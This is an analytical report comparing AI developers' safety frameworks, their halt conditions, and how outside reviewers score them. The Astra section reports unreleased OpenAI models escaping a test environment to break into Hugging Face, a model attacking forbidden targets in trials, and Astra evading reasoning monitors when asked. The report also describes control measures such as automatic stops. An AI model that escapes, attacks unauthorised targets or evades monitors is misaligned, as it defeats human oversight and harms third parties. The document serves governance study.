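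| Naver (June 2024) | A special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails | "AI systems should not be deployed" | Release | Not stated |
| Naver, version 2.0 (July 2026) | None | None | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Shanghai framework 1.0 (July 2025) | A model crosses a red line | Suspend development, deployment or both | The developer chooses | The risks are adequately reduced |
| Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | None | None | Nothing | Not applicable |
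| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | The company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | Not to develop or deploy the model at all | Both | Not stated |

G42 must restrict a model's deployment if safeguards such as filters are inadequate, and pause its further development if security is inadequate. This split makes sense because weak filters do little harm until outsiders can use the model, whereas a thief can take the weights during training, and further training makes them more worth stealing. But read literally, the rule could let a model with inadequate security stay on the market, because only its further development has to pause. "Restricted" is also vague, since it could mean a total ban or slightly fewer customers.

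Amazon has the opposite gap, because if its safeguards fail, it withholds the model from customers but can keep training it. Microsoft's clause covers both training and release, and has no exceptions. The company also aims to bring every model down to medium risk after mitigation, which gives the clause a rough standard. Its weakness is that Microsoft alone decides when it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" a risk.

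Meta's "stop development" clause is less absolute than it sounds. If a model seems to enable a catastrophic scenario, Meta pauses, tries to reduce the risk, and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds new threat scenarios to its framework and reassesses the model, which could then fall below the critical threshold without any new safeguard. The clause also covers only models that "uniquely" enable the scenario, so the halt might not apply once a rival's model can do the same thing.

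Google lists examples of when it would accept the risk of further development or deployment, but never writes that it will stop. A model that meets none of the examples presumably has to wait, though because they are only examples, Google could also accept the risk on other grounds. Version 3.1 of its framework is firmer about release, which must wait until a safety case has been accepted.

Most of these triggers depend on a developer concluding that its own safeguards have failed. Magic and xAI instead set numerical thresholds. Magic's commitment takes effect when a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, at the end of a training run. Anyone can check that score, but Magic would halt because tests for danger were missing, not because a test had found danger. xAI requires a model to be dishonest in fewer than half of the test cases on MASK, a test of honesty.

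G42 uses a shortcut that could prevent its halt from being triggered. If a G42 model scores lower on public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves effort on weak models, but it would miss a dangerous specialised model that scores poorly on those benchmarks.

The companies themselves decide whether to stop, and none of the frameworks lets an outside body order a halt. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision, which can include "accepting any residual risks". A board committee oversees these decisions. Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The clauses that METR quotes from Microsoft, Meta and Amazon don't specify who decides.

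The European Union's Code of Practice is slightly broader in scope because it also covers use inside the company. Its signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they define what is acceptable themselves. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, but the passages METR quotes don't specify when they must stop.

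### Stopping under the Chinese and Korean texts

The Shanghai framework has a clearer halt condition than several of the US frameworks because it defines both a trigger, the red line, and a condition for resuming. It does not specify which activities must stop, so a developer could withdraw a model from the public, keep training it and still follow the guidance. The laboratory's 2025 tests put no model in the red zone, so the halt condition has not yet been used.

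The seventeen signatories of the Chinese industry commitments promised to test their models and manage the risks, but they didn't promise to stop training or releasing a model. China's state-backed governance framework calls for an emergency response to extreme risks, which might include shutting a model down, but this provision doesn't specify which test results would require a developer to stop.

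Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to stop training or releasing a model under some conditions when they signed the Seoul commitments. None of the three had published thresholds by late 2025, so there was no agreed point at which the promise would take effect.

Naver is in a similar position. Its 2024 rule was already tentative, because the company introduced the case for withholding a system with "In theory", and version 2.0 dropped the rule. Naver's Seoul promise still stands, but its current framework has no threshold for applying it.

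### How Anthropic's duty to pause became conditional

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set out what the company would do if it could not immediately provide the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If these measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one. For a security problem, it would delete the weights, which no other clause in the table requires. It would also compare models still in training with the one that had crossed the threshold, and pause training if a new model was at least as capable. The company also promised to run exercises to prepare for a pause.

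Anthropic now argues that this approach overlooked a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, it says, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do useful safety research. When it announced the change in February 2026, Anthropic added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It had considered defining those standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

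This argument is more convincing for long pauses than for short ones. If one of several evenly matched companies stopped for a year, a less careful rival might well take the lead. A pause of a few weeks is less likely to have that effect. OpenAI held up parts of its work on Astra in August 2026 and still released the model at the start of September. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and that it met the ASL-3 standard on its own at a reasonable cost. It could have kept a firm duty to pause for a limited time and dropped only the open-ended one.

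Instead, Appendix A of the new policy contains three commitments, each for a different competitive situation. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress and a further speed-up looks likely.

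- "Anthropic in the lead" applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then has to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it can. The duty lapses if the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge it, and delay until it does.
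- "General upleveling" is Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard. It does not require a delay.

These scenarios leave out the most worrying case. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have models that can automate AI research, and one rival is careless. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. The omission is deliberate, since Anthropic rewrote its policy for this situation. The company is therefore bound to stop only when stopping would do little harm to its competitive position, because nobody is close behind or everyone close behind is careful too.

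A model's ability to help make weapons doesn't trigger either duty by itself. A model that could replace the experts needed to design a new pathogen, but could not automate AI research, would not be "highly capable" as Anthropic defines the term. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic would have had to withdraw a model that could help a novice make a known weapon if the model's safeguards weren't ready.

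Another difficulty is that AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. In doubtful cases it will use its "best judgment". A company in a close race has an incentive to judge that its lead is small or that its rivals are careless.

Anthropic can still choose to pause in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover, a provision it added in version 3.1. The current text commits it to "strongly consider" doing so where that would make its models safer. The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced in late November 2026 is the kind of step that this wording allows. But an outsider could not show that Anthropic had broken its promise to consider pausing just because it carried on.

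### OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals

OpenAI's safeguards apply by default, and a rival's behaviour can only loosen them. If a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area after confirming the facts and announcing the change. It may also do so if the rival has developed such a system but not released it. OpenAI must share information to show that its own safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

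OpenAI's policy differs from Anthropic's mainly in what it requires when a company doesn't know enough about its competitors. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful. OpenAI's clause is stricter in practice because companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models.

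Under the clause, a competitor's behaviour can't directly cancel a halt but could still shorten one. OpenAI's halt at Critical ends once it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and a competitor's careless release would let OpenAI lower that standard.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release. None of the conditions in the competitor clause applies to that judgement, so OpenAI could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without announcing that it had changed its requirements.

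### Astra in August 2026

The sequence began in July 2026, when a different set of unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The events that followed overlap, and OpenAI described some of them only later.

- **After the break-in.** OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then went through these workloads one by one and let some of them resume under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.
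- **7 August.** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.
- **18 August.** OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A "significant number" of Astra workloads also remained paused, while others that met the requirements continued, as did smaller training runs and tests. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.
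- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **1 September.** OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.
- **3 September.** OpenAI released Astra.

The finding on 1 September rested largely on tests in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The version it attacked turned out to lack some of the browser's usual protections, so the testers asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Outside evidence was more mixed. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges,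 compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its successful attacks was on a fully hardened target. Although OpenAI could have used that result to argue that Astra was below the threshold, it did not make that argument.

According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI tried to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, adding classifiers, and applying stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers could still have blocked requests that the model did not refuse.

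The other danger was that Astra might attack something on its own initiative. To prevent this, OpenAI relied on training the model to stay within its instructions, and on monitors that track its reasoning and actions and can stop it. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked forbidden targets in 56 percent of trials when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The monitors are less reassuring, because OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, and that it could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to.

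### How far OpenAI kept to its rule

Whether OpenAI kept to the words "halt further development" depends on when its rule took effect.

If the rule took effect on 7 August, the natural reading is that OpenAI had to stop all development of Astra until it had worked out what a Critical standard meant. OpenAI did not stop all development, but it listed stricter controls in the same announcement. It could argue that listing them specified its safeguards, so the required halt ended as soon as it began. If the rule took effect only with the formal finding, 25 days later, the safeguards already existed and no halt was required. OpenAI can claim to have complied on either reading, which suggests that the clause demands little.

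"Specified" is the weakest word in the requirement, because a company can specify a safeguard just by writing it down. A separate provision is stricter, requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but the framework contains no Critical standard to check them against. OpenAI wrote the standard in August, and its leadership then decided, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

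In some ways OpenAI did more than its rule required. It acted on an inconclusive result. It let each workload resume only when that workload met the new requirements, which is stricter than waiting for a document. It also barred staff from using Astra models widely as coding agents inside the company until the models had passed alignment tests and a period of restricted use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

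The delay was modest, however. The release came less than four weeks after the first announcement, and the large training run restarted before OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the leading companies preferred to call such steps "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI also had not finished updating its framework, most of which dated back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

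On balance, OpenAI followed the purpose of its rule fairly well, because it delayed dangerous work until protection was better. It followed the literal wording only on a generous reading, because it did not halt development in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

The break-in seems to have stopped more work than the threshold did. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it linked the two-week training pause to the break-in. No model had reached Critical by then, so the framework's halt clause didn't require the pause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A halt condition based on capability has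 the same weakness, because it can't take effect if the developer underestimates the model.

The other frameworks would have led to quite different results for a model like Astra. If they could not reduce the risk enough, Microsoft would have had to pause both development and release, while Amazon would have had to pause only the release. G42 would have had to pause development if its security fell short of level 2. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI rated Astra below even its High threshold for AI self-improvement, so Appendix A would probably not have required Anthropic to delay. Version 2.0 of Naver's framework would have required safety measures suited to the service.

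OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a model quickly. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the safeguards OpenAI published on 18 November. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research workload to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. The automatic stop has a clear trigger and needs nobody's approval, and no clause in the Preparedness Framework offers both.

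The framework's halt clause for cybersecurity may now have little effect, because it applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards, and OpenAI considers that it has. The next model with Critical cyber capability will need protections like Astra's, but OpenAI need not halt anything when it arrives. The matching clauses for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement are still untested. To prepare for the biological threshold, OpenAI has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts and is drawing up a list of safeguards it might use. If it finishes that work before a model crosses the threshold, it will never have to halt under the biology clause.

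## How do analysts score the difference?

By METR's simple count of what the documents contain, G42's framework is as complete as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by SaferAI researchers, grades the frameworks and puts G42's about ten points out of 100 behind those two, but ahead of every other US framework. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is the only one of the three assessments that includes Chinese developers, but it doesn't grade G42 or Naver.

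| | METR's comparison | SaferAI's study | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | The text of twelve frameworks | The text of the same twelve | The documents and conduct of nine companies |
| Who scores | METR | Four SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Scale | Nine elements, present or absent | 65 weighted criteria, 0 to 100 percent | 37 indicators in six domains, F to A+ |
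| Companies without a framework | Left out | Left out | Graded, usually very low |
| Evidence up to | December 2025 | Late 2025 | 3 June 2026 |

### METR's count

METR recorded whether each framework contained nine elements. Five of them are capability thresholds, weight security, deployment mitigations, and conditions for halting deployment and development. The other four are full elicitation (testing a model in ways that don't underestimate it), the timing and frequency of tests, accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. METR doesn't add up the results, but its table gives these totals:

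| Framework | Elements | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment; full elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development; full elicitation; timing of tests |
| Naver (2024 text) | 5 | Thresholds; weight security; halting development; full elicitation |
| Nvidia | 5 | Thresholds; halting deployment; full elicitation; timing of tests |
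| Cohere, a Canadian developer | 4 | Thresholds; both halt conditions; full elicitation; timing of tests |

These totals can't measure how specific a framework is. All twelve documents include deployment mitigations, accountability and a plan for updates, so every company gets the same three points. Six frameworks tie at nine, and a company at the top can't raise its score by adding detail.

The problem is clearest in the security of model weights. Amazon's description of its security fills nearly three pages, while xAI's framework states only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards", yet both count as present. Firm and hedged promises also count equally, so Google's examples of acceptable risk earn the same two points for halting as Microsoft's promise to pause.

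METR doesn't present its table as a ranking and warns that some of the policies differ substantially. It notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. G42's full total is less surprising because METR advised the company on its framework. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so a company that took its advice was likely to cover everything on its list.

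A missing element is more informative than one that is included, because detail elsewhere in Naver's 2024 text does not make up for the elements it lacks.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI rated AI companies in October 2024 using everything they had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. For the newer study it looked only at the frameworks, partly because the old method could favour large companies, which publish more.

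The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. On each criterion a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50 means it covers the subject with important gaps. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher initially scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see which ones they disagree with.

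The overall scores run from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard developed by industries with decades of experience. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach only 54 percent.

G42 ranks third with 24 percent, and Naver ranks second from last with 10 percent. US companies alone score from 11 to 34 percent, so there is no simple regional pattern.

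G42 owes its rank largely to governance, where it scores 38 percent, ahead of OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. The researchers gave it 90 percent each for its management risk committee, yearly external audits, anonymous reporting channels and promises to share information with industry and the Emirati government. Without the governance criteria, G42 would average about 20 percent and drop to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Naver would drop to last, because its best score, 90 percent for giving final decisions to the board or its risk committee, is also for governance.

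Only some of the criteria concern what a developer must do at a threshold, and five of them correspond closely to the subjects compared here. Two cover whether each threshold has a clear outcome that security or deployment safeguards must achieve, two cover whether the framework defines the measures precisely, and one covers whether the company will stop if its safeguards fall short.

| Framework | Overall | Security outcome | Security measures | Deployment outcome | Deployment measures | Halting |
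|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 34% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 20% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 75% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
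| Nvidia | 16% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Naver, 2024 text | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The table supports the reading that OpenAI lists security measures without naming an attacker and that Google does roughly the reverse. The overall score is a poor guide to how specific the safeguards are, because the criteria on security, deployment and halting, including those on evidence and outside checks, carry only about 15 percent of the study's total weight. If only those criteria counted, with the study's own weights, Anthropic would score about 40 percent, while OpenAI and Amazon, which is joint sixth overall, would score about 39. G42 would follow with 31, just ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Naver would be last with 6.

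A graded method can also detect wording changes that a count would miss. Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The newer text also dropped an example of how much AI progress would have to accelerate to cross one threshold. The researchers lowered Google's scores for both changes.

But some individual scores are hard to defend. G42 gets 25 percent for halting because it pauses development only for a security failure and describes no process for withdrawing a model. xAI gets 50 percent for saying it "may" temporarily shut a system down, a clause the researchers call heavily hedged. Given their rule about discretionary language, G42's commitment, which uses the word "must", arguably deserved at least as high a score.

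xAI's limit of 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions also earns surprisingly little. The study gives xAI nothing for numerical deployment outcomes and 10 percent for numerical risk thresholds. Yet one of the researchers' own examples of what they wanted, a refusal rate above 99 percent, is the same kind of number. On security measures, by contrast, xAI may have been unlucky to get zero. It did mention the subject, if barely, which on the study's scale should be worth 10 percent.

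SaferAI helped G42 with its framework, which is another reason for caution, although the study discloses it. The researchers also note that 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers. The leaders may be able to learn from these companies, or these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation could well apply to G42, whose promise on model weights is among the broadest of the twelve.

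A high score means only that a company has described a safeguard fully. The researchers say they don't judge whether the safeguard is well designed, so a threshold set far too high could still score well.

### One security level under both methods

G42's Security Mitigation Level 2 can serve as an example. Its closest scored counterpart in the US is the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The two have similar biological thresholds. (Google's level 2+ might be closer still, but Google added it only after SaferAI had scored version 3.0.)

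G42's full text lists more controls at this level than the company's summary does. Under the full text, G42 limits access to model weights by role and approved location, restricts repeated attempts with the same credentials, and puts the systems that hold the weights on a separate part of the network. Internal and external teams also test the defences.

| Test | G42, level 2 | Anthropic, ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
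| METR: is weight security present? | Yes | Yes |
| SaferAI: a clear outcome for every threshold | 90% | 50% |
| SaferAI: the outcome as a number | 0% | 10% |
| *Combined score for outcome* | *45%* | *30%* |
| SaferAI: precisely defined measures | 50% | 50% |
| SaferAI: evidence that the measures are enough | 10% | 25% |
| *Combined score for measures* | *34%* | *40%* |

The presence test gives a tie. Under the graded rubric, G42 leads on the outcome and Anthropic on the measures. The outcome score is a plain average of its two parts. For measures, precision counts for 60 percent and evidence for 40:

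- G42: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34
- Anthropic: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40

The score for a third criterion, verification by outsiders, replaces this result if it is higher. G42 gets 10 percent on this criterion and Anthropic gets 25 percent, so neither company's result changes.

G42 scored higher than Anthropic on the outcome, even though Anthropic described the attackers more exactly. Anthropic listed seven groups that its standard covered and explained which others it left out. G42 wrote "state sponsored, organized crime, terrorist, etc." and promised to make theft by any of them "highly unlikely". Anthropic lost marks partly because it claimed protection only against "most" attackers. It also lost marks because the criterion covers every threshold in a framework, and Anthropic had defined a second, more dangerous level of weapons capability without yet defining the security standard for it.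 G42 had only one threshold for each danger, so it had fewer standards to define.

A company can therefore score better on this criterion by setting fewer thresholds. The rubric partly corrects for this by separately scoring how well companies define the thresholds themselves, where Anthropic gets 50 percent and G42 gets 25 percent. But a reader who compared only these two security levels and cared mainly about exact wording could reasonably rank Anthropic first on the outcome too.

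Anthropic and G42 both scored 50 percent for precise measures, but for different reasons. Anthropic earned much of its score from a detailed list for ASL-2 and described the next level, ASL-3, mostly through general aims and examples. G42 gave controls for levels 2 and 3 but none for level 4. G42's list is arguably more useful to an auditor when a model has just crossed the biological threshold, because it covers the level that the threshold triggers.

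In SaferAI's rubric, only the evidence criterion, on which G42 scores 10 percent, reflects the mismatch between G42's promise and its controls. Taken alone, its score of 90 for the outcome makes G42's security look much stronger than the rest of the text supports.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts in AI research and governance read evidence on each company and graded it in six domains. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The panel included Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

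One of the six domains is Safety Frameworks. It has four indicators, on identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, which are also SaferAI's four groups. The grades in that domain are as follows:

| Company | Published framework | Safety Frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
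| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | No | F | F |

xAI's published framework earned it only one step more than Z.ai and Alibaba got without one. The institute explains that nothing in xAI's procedures connects its thresholds to decisions about deployment. For the Chinese companies, it writes that the ratings largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". A missing framework therefore doesn't mean an automatic F, because the reviewers can give credit for what the law requires.

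It is less clear why DeepSeek got an F under the same laws. Companies could give the index unpublished information through a survey, but whether they responded doesn't explain the grade. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded, yet Alibaba got the better grade. Z.ai did respond and got the same grade for frameworks as Alibaba.

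The letter grades correspond to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. The five US companies average 1.9 for safety frameworks, and the three Chinese companies average 0.5. The gap is wider for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. The US companies average 1.8 there, and all three Chinese companies got an F. The averages are almost equal for current harms, at 1.5 for the US companies and 1.4 for the Chinese ones. That domain covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military use. The Chinese companies therefore do worst on published commitments and tests concerning extreme risks, and much better where reviewers can examine products already in use.

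Two evidence sheets from November 2025 show the information available to reviewers. The sheet on risk analysis covers how much risk a company accepts and whether it has translated that level into thresholds with matching safeguards (Future of Life Institute). The sheet on risk treatment covers which measures the company will use and how it will keep checking that they work (Future of Life Institute). Both compare the frameworks with the European Union's Code of Practice.

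For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, every entry on both sheets is "No safety framework publicly found". This is a search result, not a score. A company with safeguards, such as chatbot filters and encrypted weights, would get the same entry if it hadn't published a framework. The sheets list only documents that a company has issued itself, so the joint pledge of December 2024 and the Shanghai framework don't count.

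The entries for US companies contain comments instead of marks. In the entry for Anthropic's version 2.2, reviewers could read that the ASL-3 measures were "high-level outcomes" without measurable protocols. The sheet quotes Google's expectation that concrete security measures will "evolve substantially". It also records some company practice, such as Google testing more often and speeding up its safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattacks. SaferAI would have ignored that response because it isn't part of the framework.

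The two organisations sometimes disagree about what a framework says. According to the institute's sheet, Meta has no control standards to match its thresholds, but SaferAI gave Meta 75 percent for matching thresholds with security outcomes, citing Meta's rule that only a small number of experts may have access to a model at the critical level. The institute's sheet also describes OpenAI's security controls as "illustrative examples", which seems too harsh because OpenAI's framework requires those practices at High.

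Rankings differ for a similar reason. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the index puts Google well ahead. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, also favors Google, giving it 20 percent and Meta 5, according to SaferAI. SaferAI attributes the difference to its own focus on explicit commitments. Other scorecards also count safety research and reports on individual models, which can help a company whose framework relies heavily on the word "may".

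The index judges frameworks much as it did before, but its grades have changed. The previous edition graded eight companies on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, 2025). The highest grade for safety frameworks was then a C+, which three companies received (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, 2025). Anthropic's B- in July is therefore an improvement, even though the company had dropped its firm duty to pause in the meantime. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse that change, but praised its comparatively detailed framework and its commitment to outside audits.

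Chinese organisations have produced scores too, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones and the risk indices on Concordia AI's platform measure how dangerous models are, so they can't be used to rank the frameworks.

### Scores for texts that have changed

Several of these results are for outdated versions of the documents. METR and SaferAI both scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google's framework and Naver's 2024 text, and all three companies have published newer versions. The entries for Meta and xAI are probably out of date too, because the Future of Life Institute says both have since updated their frameworks.

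Anthropic's total on METR's list would probably stay at nine, because version 3.4 still has thresholds, safeguards and conditions for delaying a model, even though those conditions now depend on competitors. Its score on SaferAI's rubric would fall only slightly. The criterion on halting carries just over 3 percent of the total weight, so Anthropic would lose at most 1.6 of its 34 points even if its score for halting fell to zero.

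Naver's total on METR's list would probably fall from five to four or fewer, because version 2.0 has no rule for withholding a system. SaferAI had given Naver 90 percent on one criterion for promising to test every three months. Naver would lose most of that credit, which is worth about one of its ten points overall. It might regain some of this under governance for its new AI Safety Center, which would leave it with a similar score even though it now promises much less about severe risks.

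SaferAI gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 33 percent overall and G42's framework 24 percent. On security, deployment and halting alone, they scored about 39 and 31 percent. This is the most reliable comparison between a US framework and one from elsewhere, because neither text has changed since SaferAI scored it.

The AI Safety Index is more recent, but its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's handling of Astra, and Z.ai's decision in August to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3.

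## Why do some frameworks name measures while others do not?

A company's products and the laws it has to satisfy seem to explain more of the difference between the frameworks than its home country does. Some frameworks may lack thresholds because their developers' models are further from the frontier, and a developer that publishes its model weights has less reason to write about theft. Developers have explained only some of their choices, so any explanation is partly inference.

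### Region, and Cohere's framework

If region decided how specific a framework is, the Canadian developer Cohere should have written something closer to OpenAI's text than G42 did. Cohere (2025) published version 1.0 of its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework in February 2025, the same month as G42's. It lists ordinary security controls, most of which an auditor could check:

- multifactor authentication and "just-in-time" access, which staff get only when they need it, with tighter limits on unreleased model weights;
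- software that watches staff devices and cloud systems for intruders;
- code reviews, penetration tests and rewards for people who report bugs;
- a penetration test by an independent firm before each significant model release.

For deployment, Cohere uses blocklists, classifiers and human review to catch unsafe outputs. Customers can also choose a "Safety Mode". The strict mode blocks profanity, explicit content and violence, while a looser one lets a teacher, for example, ask about violent events in history.

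Several of these measures are as concrete as anything on OpenAI's list, but Cohere has no capability threshold that would make them stricter for a more dangerous model. Its "bright line" for releasing a model is that tests show no significant regressions from the versions already launched. These tests include a public benchmark for biased text. The rule would not block the release of a model that was far better than its predecessor at designing a pathogen if it was no more biased and followed safety instructions just as well.

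Cohere says it left out thresholds because studies of catastrophic abilities are immature. It objects that research on biological weapons looks mainly at access to information, ignores the other steps in making a weapon and doesn't systematically compare language models with the internet. It prefers to manage risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Its reading of the biology research was defensible in early 2025. But the same principle now supports setting thresholds for cyberattacks, since OpenAI's testers watched Astra build a working attack on a widely used browser.

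G42, unlike Cohere, attached levels of protection to two thresholds. The companies' outside advisers may explain this difference better than geography does. G42 worked with METR and SaferAI, which specialise in severe risks. Cohere thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mainly on how technology affects rights and society. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and a company may well choose advisers who already share its priorities.

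### What the company sells

Cohere sells to businesses and assesses each risk in that setting. It rates the likelihood of someone using its models to write malware as low, because employers usually control what their staff do with company tools. Many customers run the models on their own servers, where Cohere can't see the questions, so it leaves monitoring to those customers. Cohere therefore could not keep a promise to filter every question. In its announcement of the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems that businesses and governments face.

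This reasoning depends on Cohere knowing who its users are. On 20 May 2026 Cohere released Command A+ under an open licence, so anyone with two high-end H100 chips can run the model without an employer's supervision. Cohere concedes in its framework that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, but version 1.0 contains no assessment for people who download the weights.

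Naver's shift to services follows a similar logic, since it does not control some of the models behind those services, which belong to other firms. NAVER (2026) also describes AI safety as "moving beyond theoretical discussion" towards real-world challenges, which is close to Cohere's argument.

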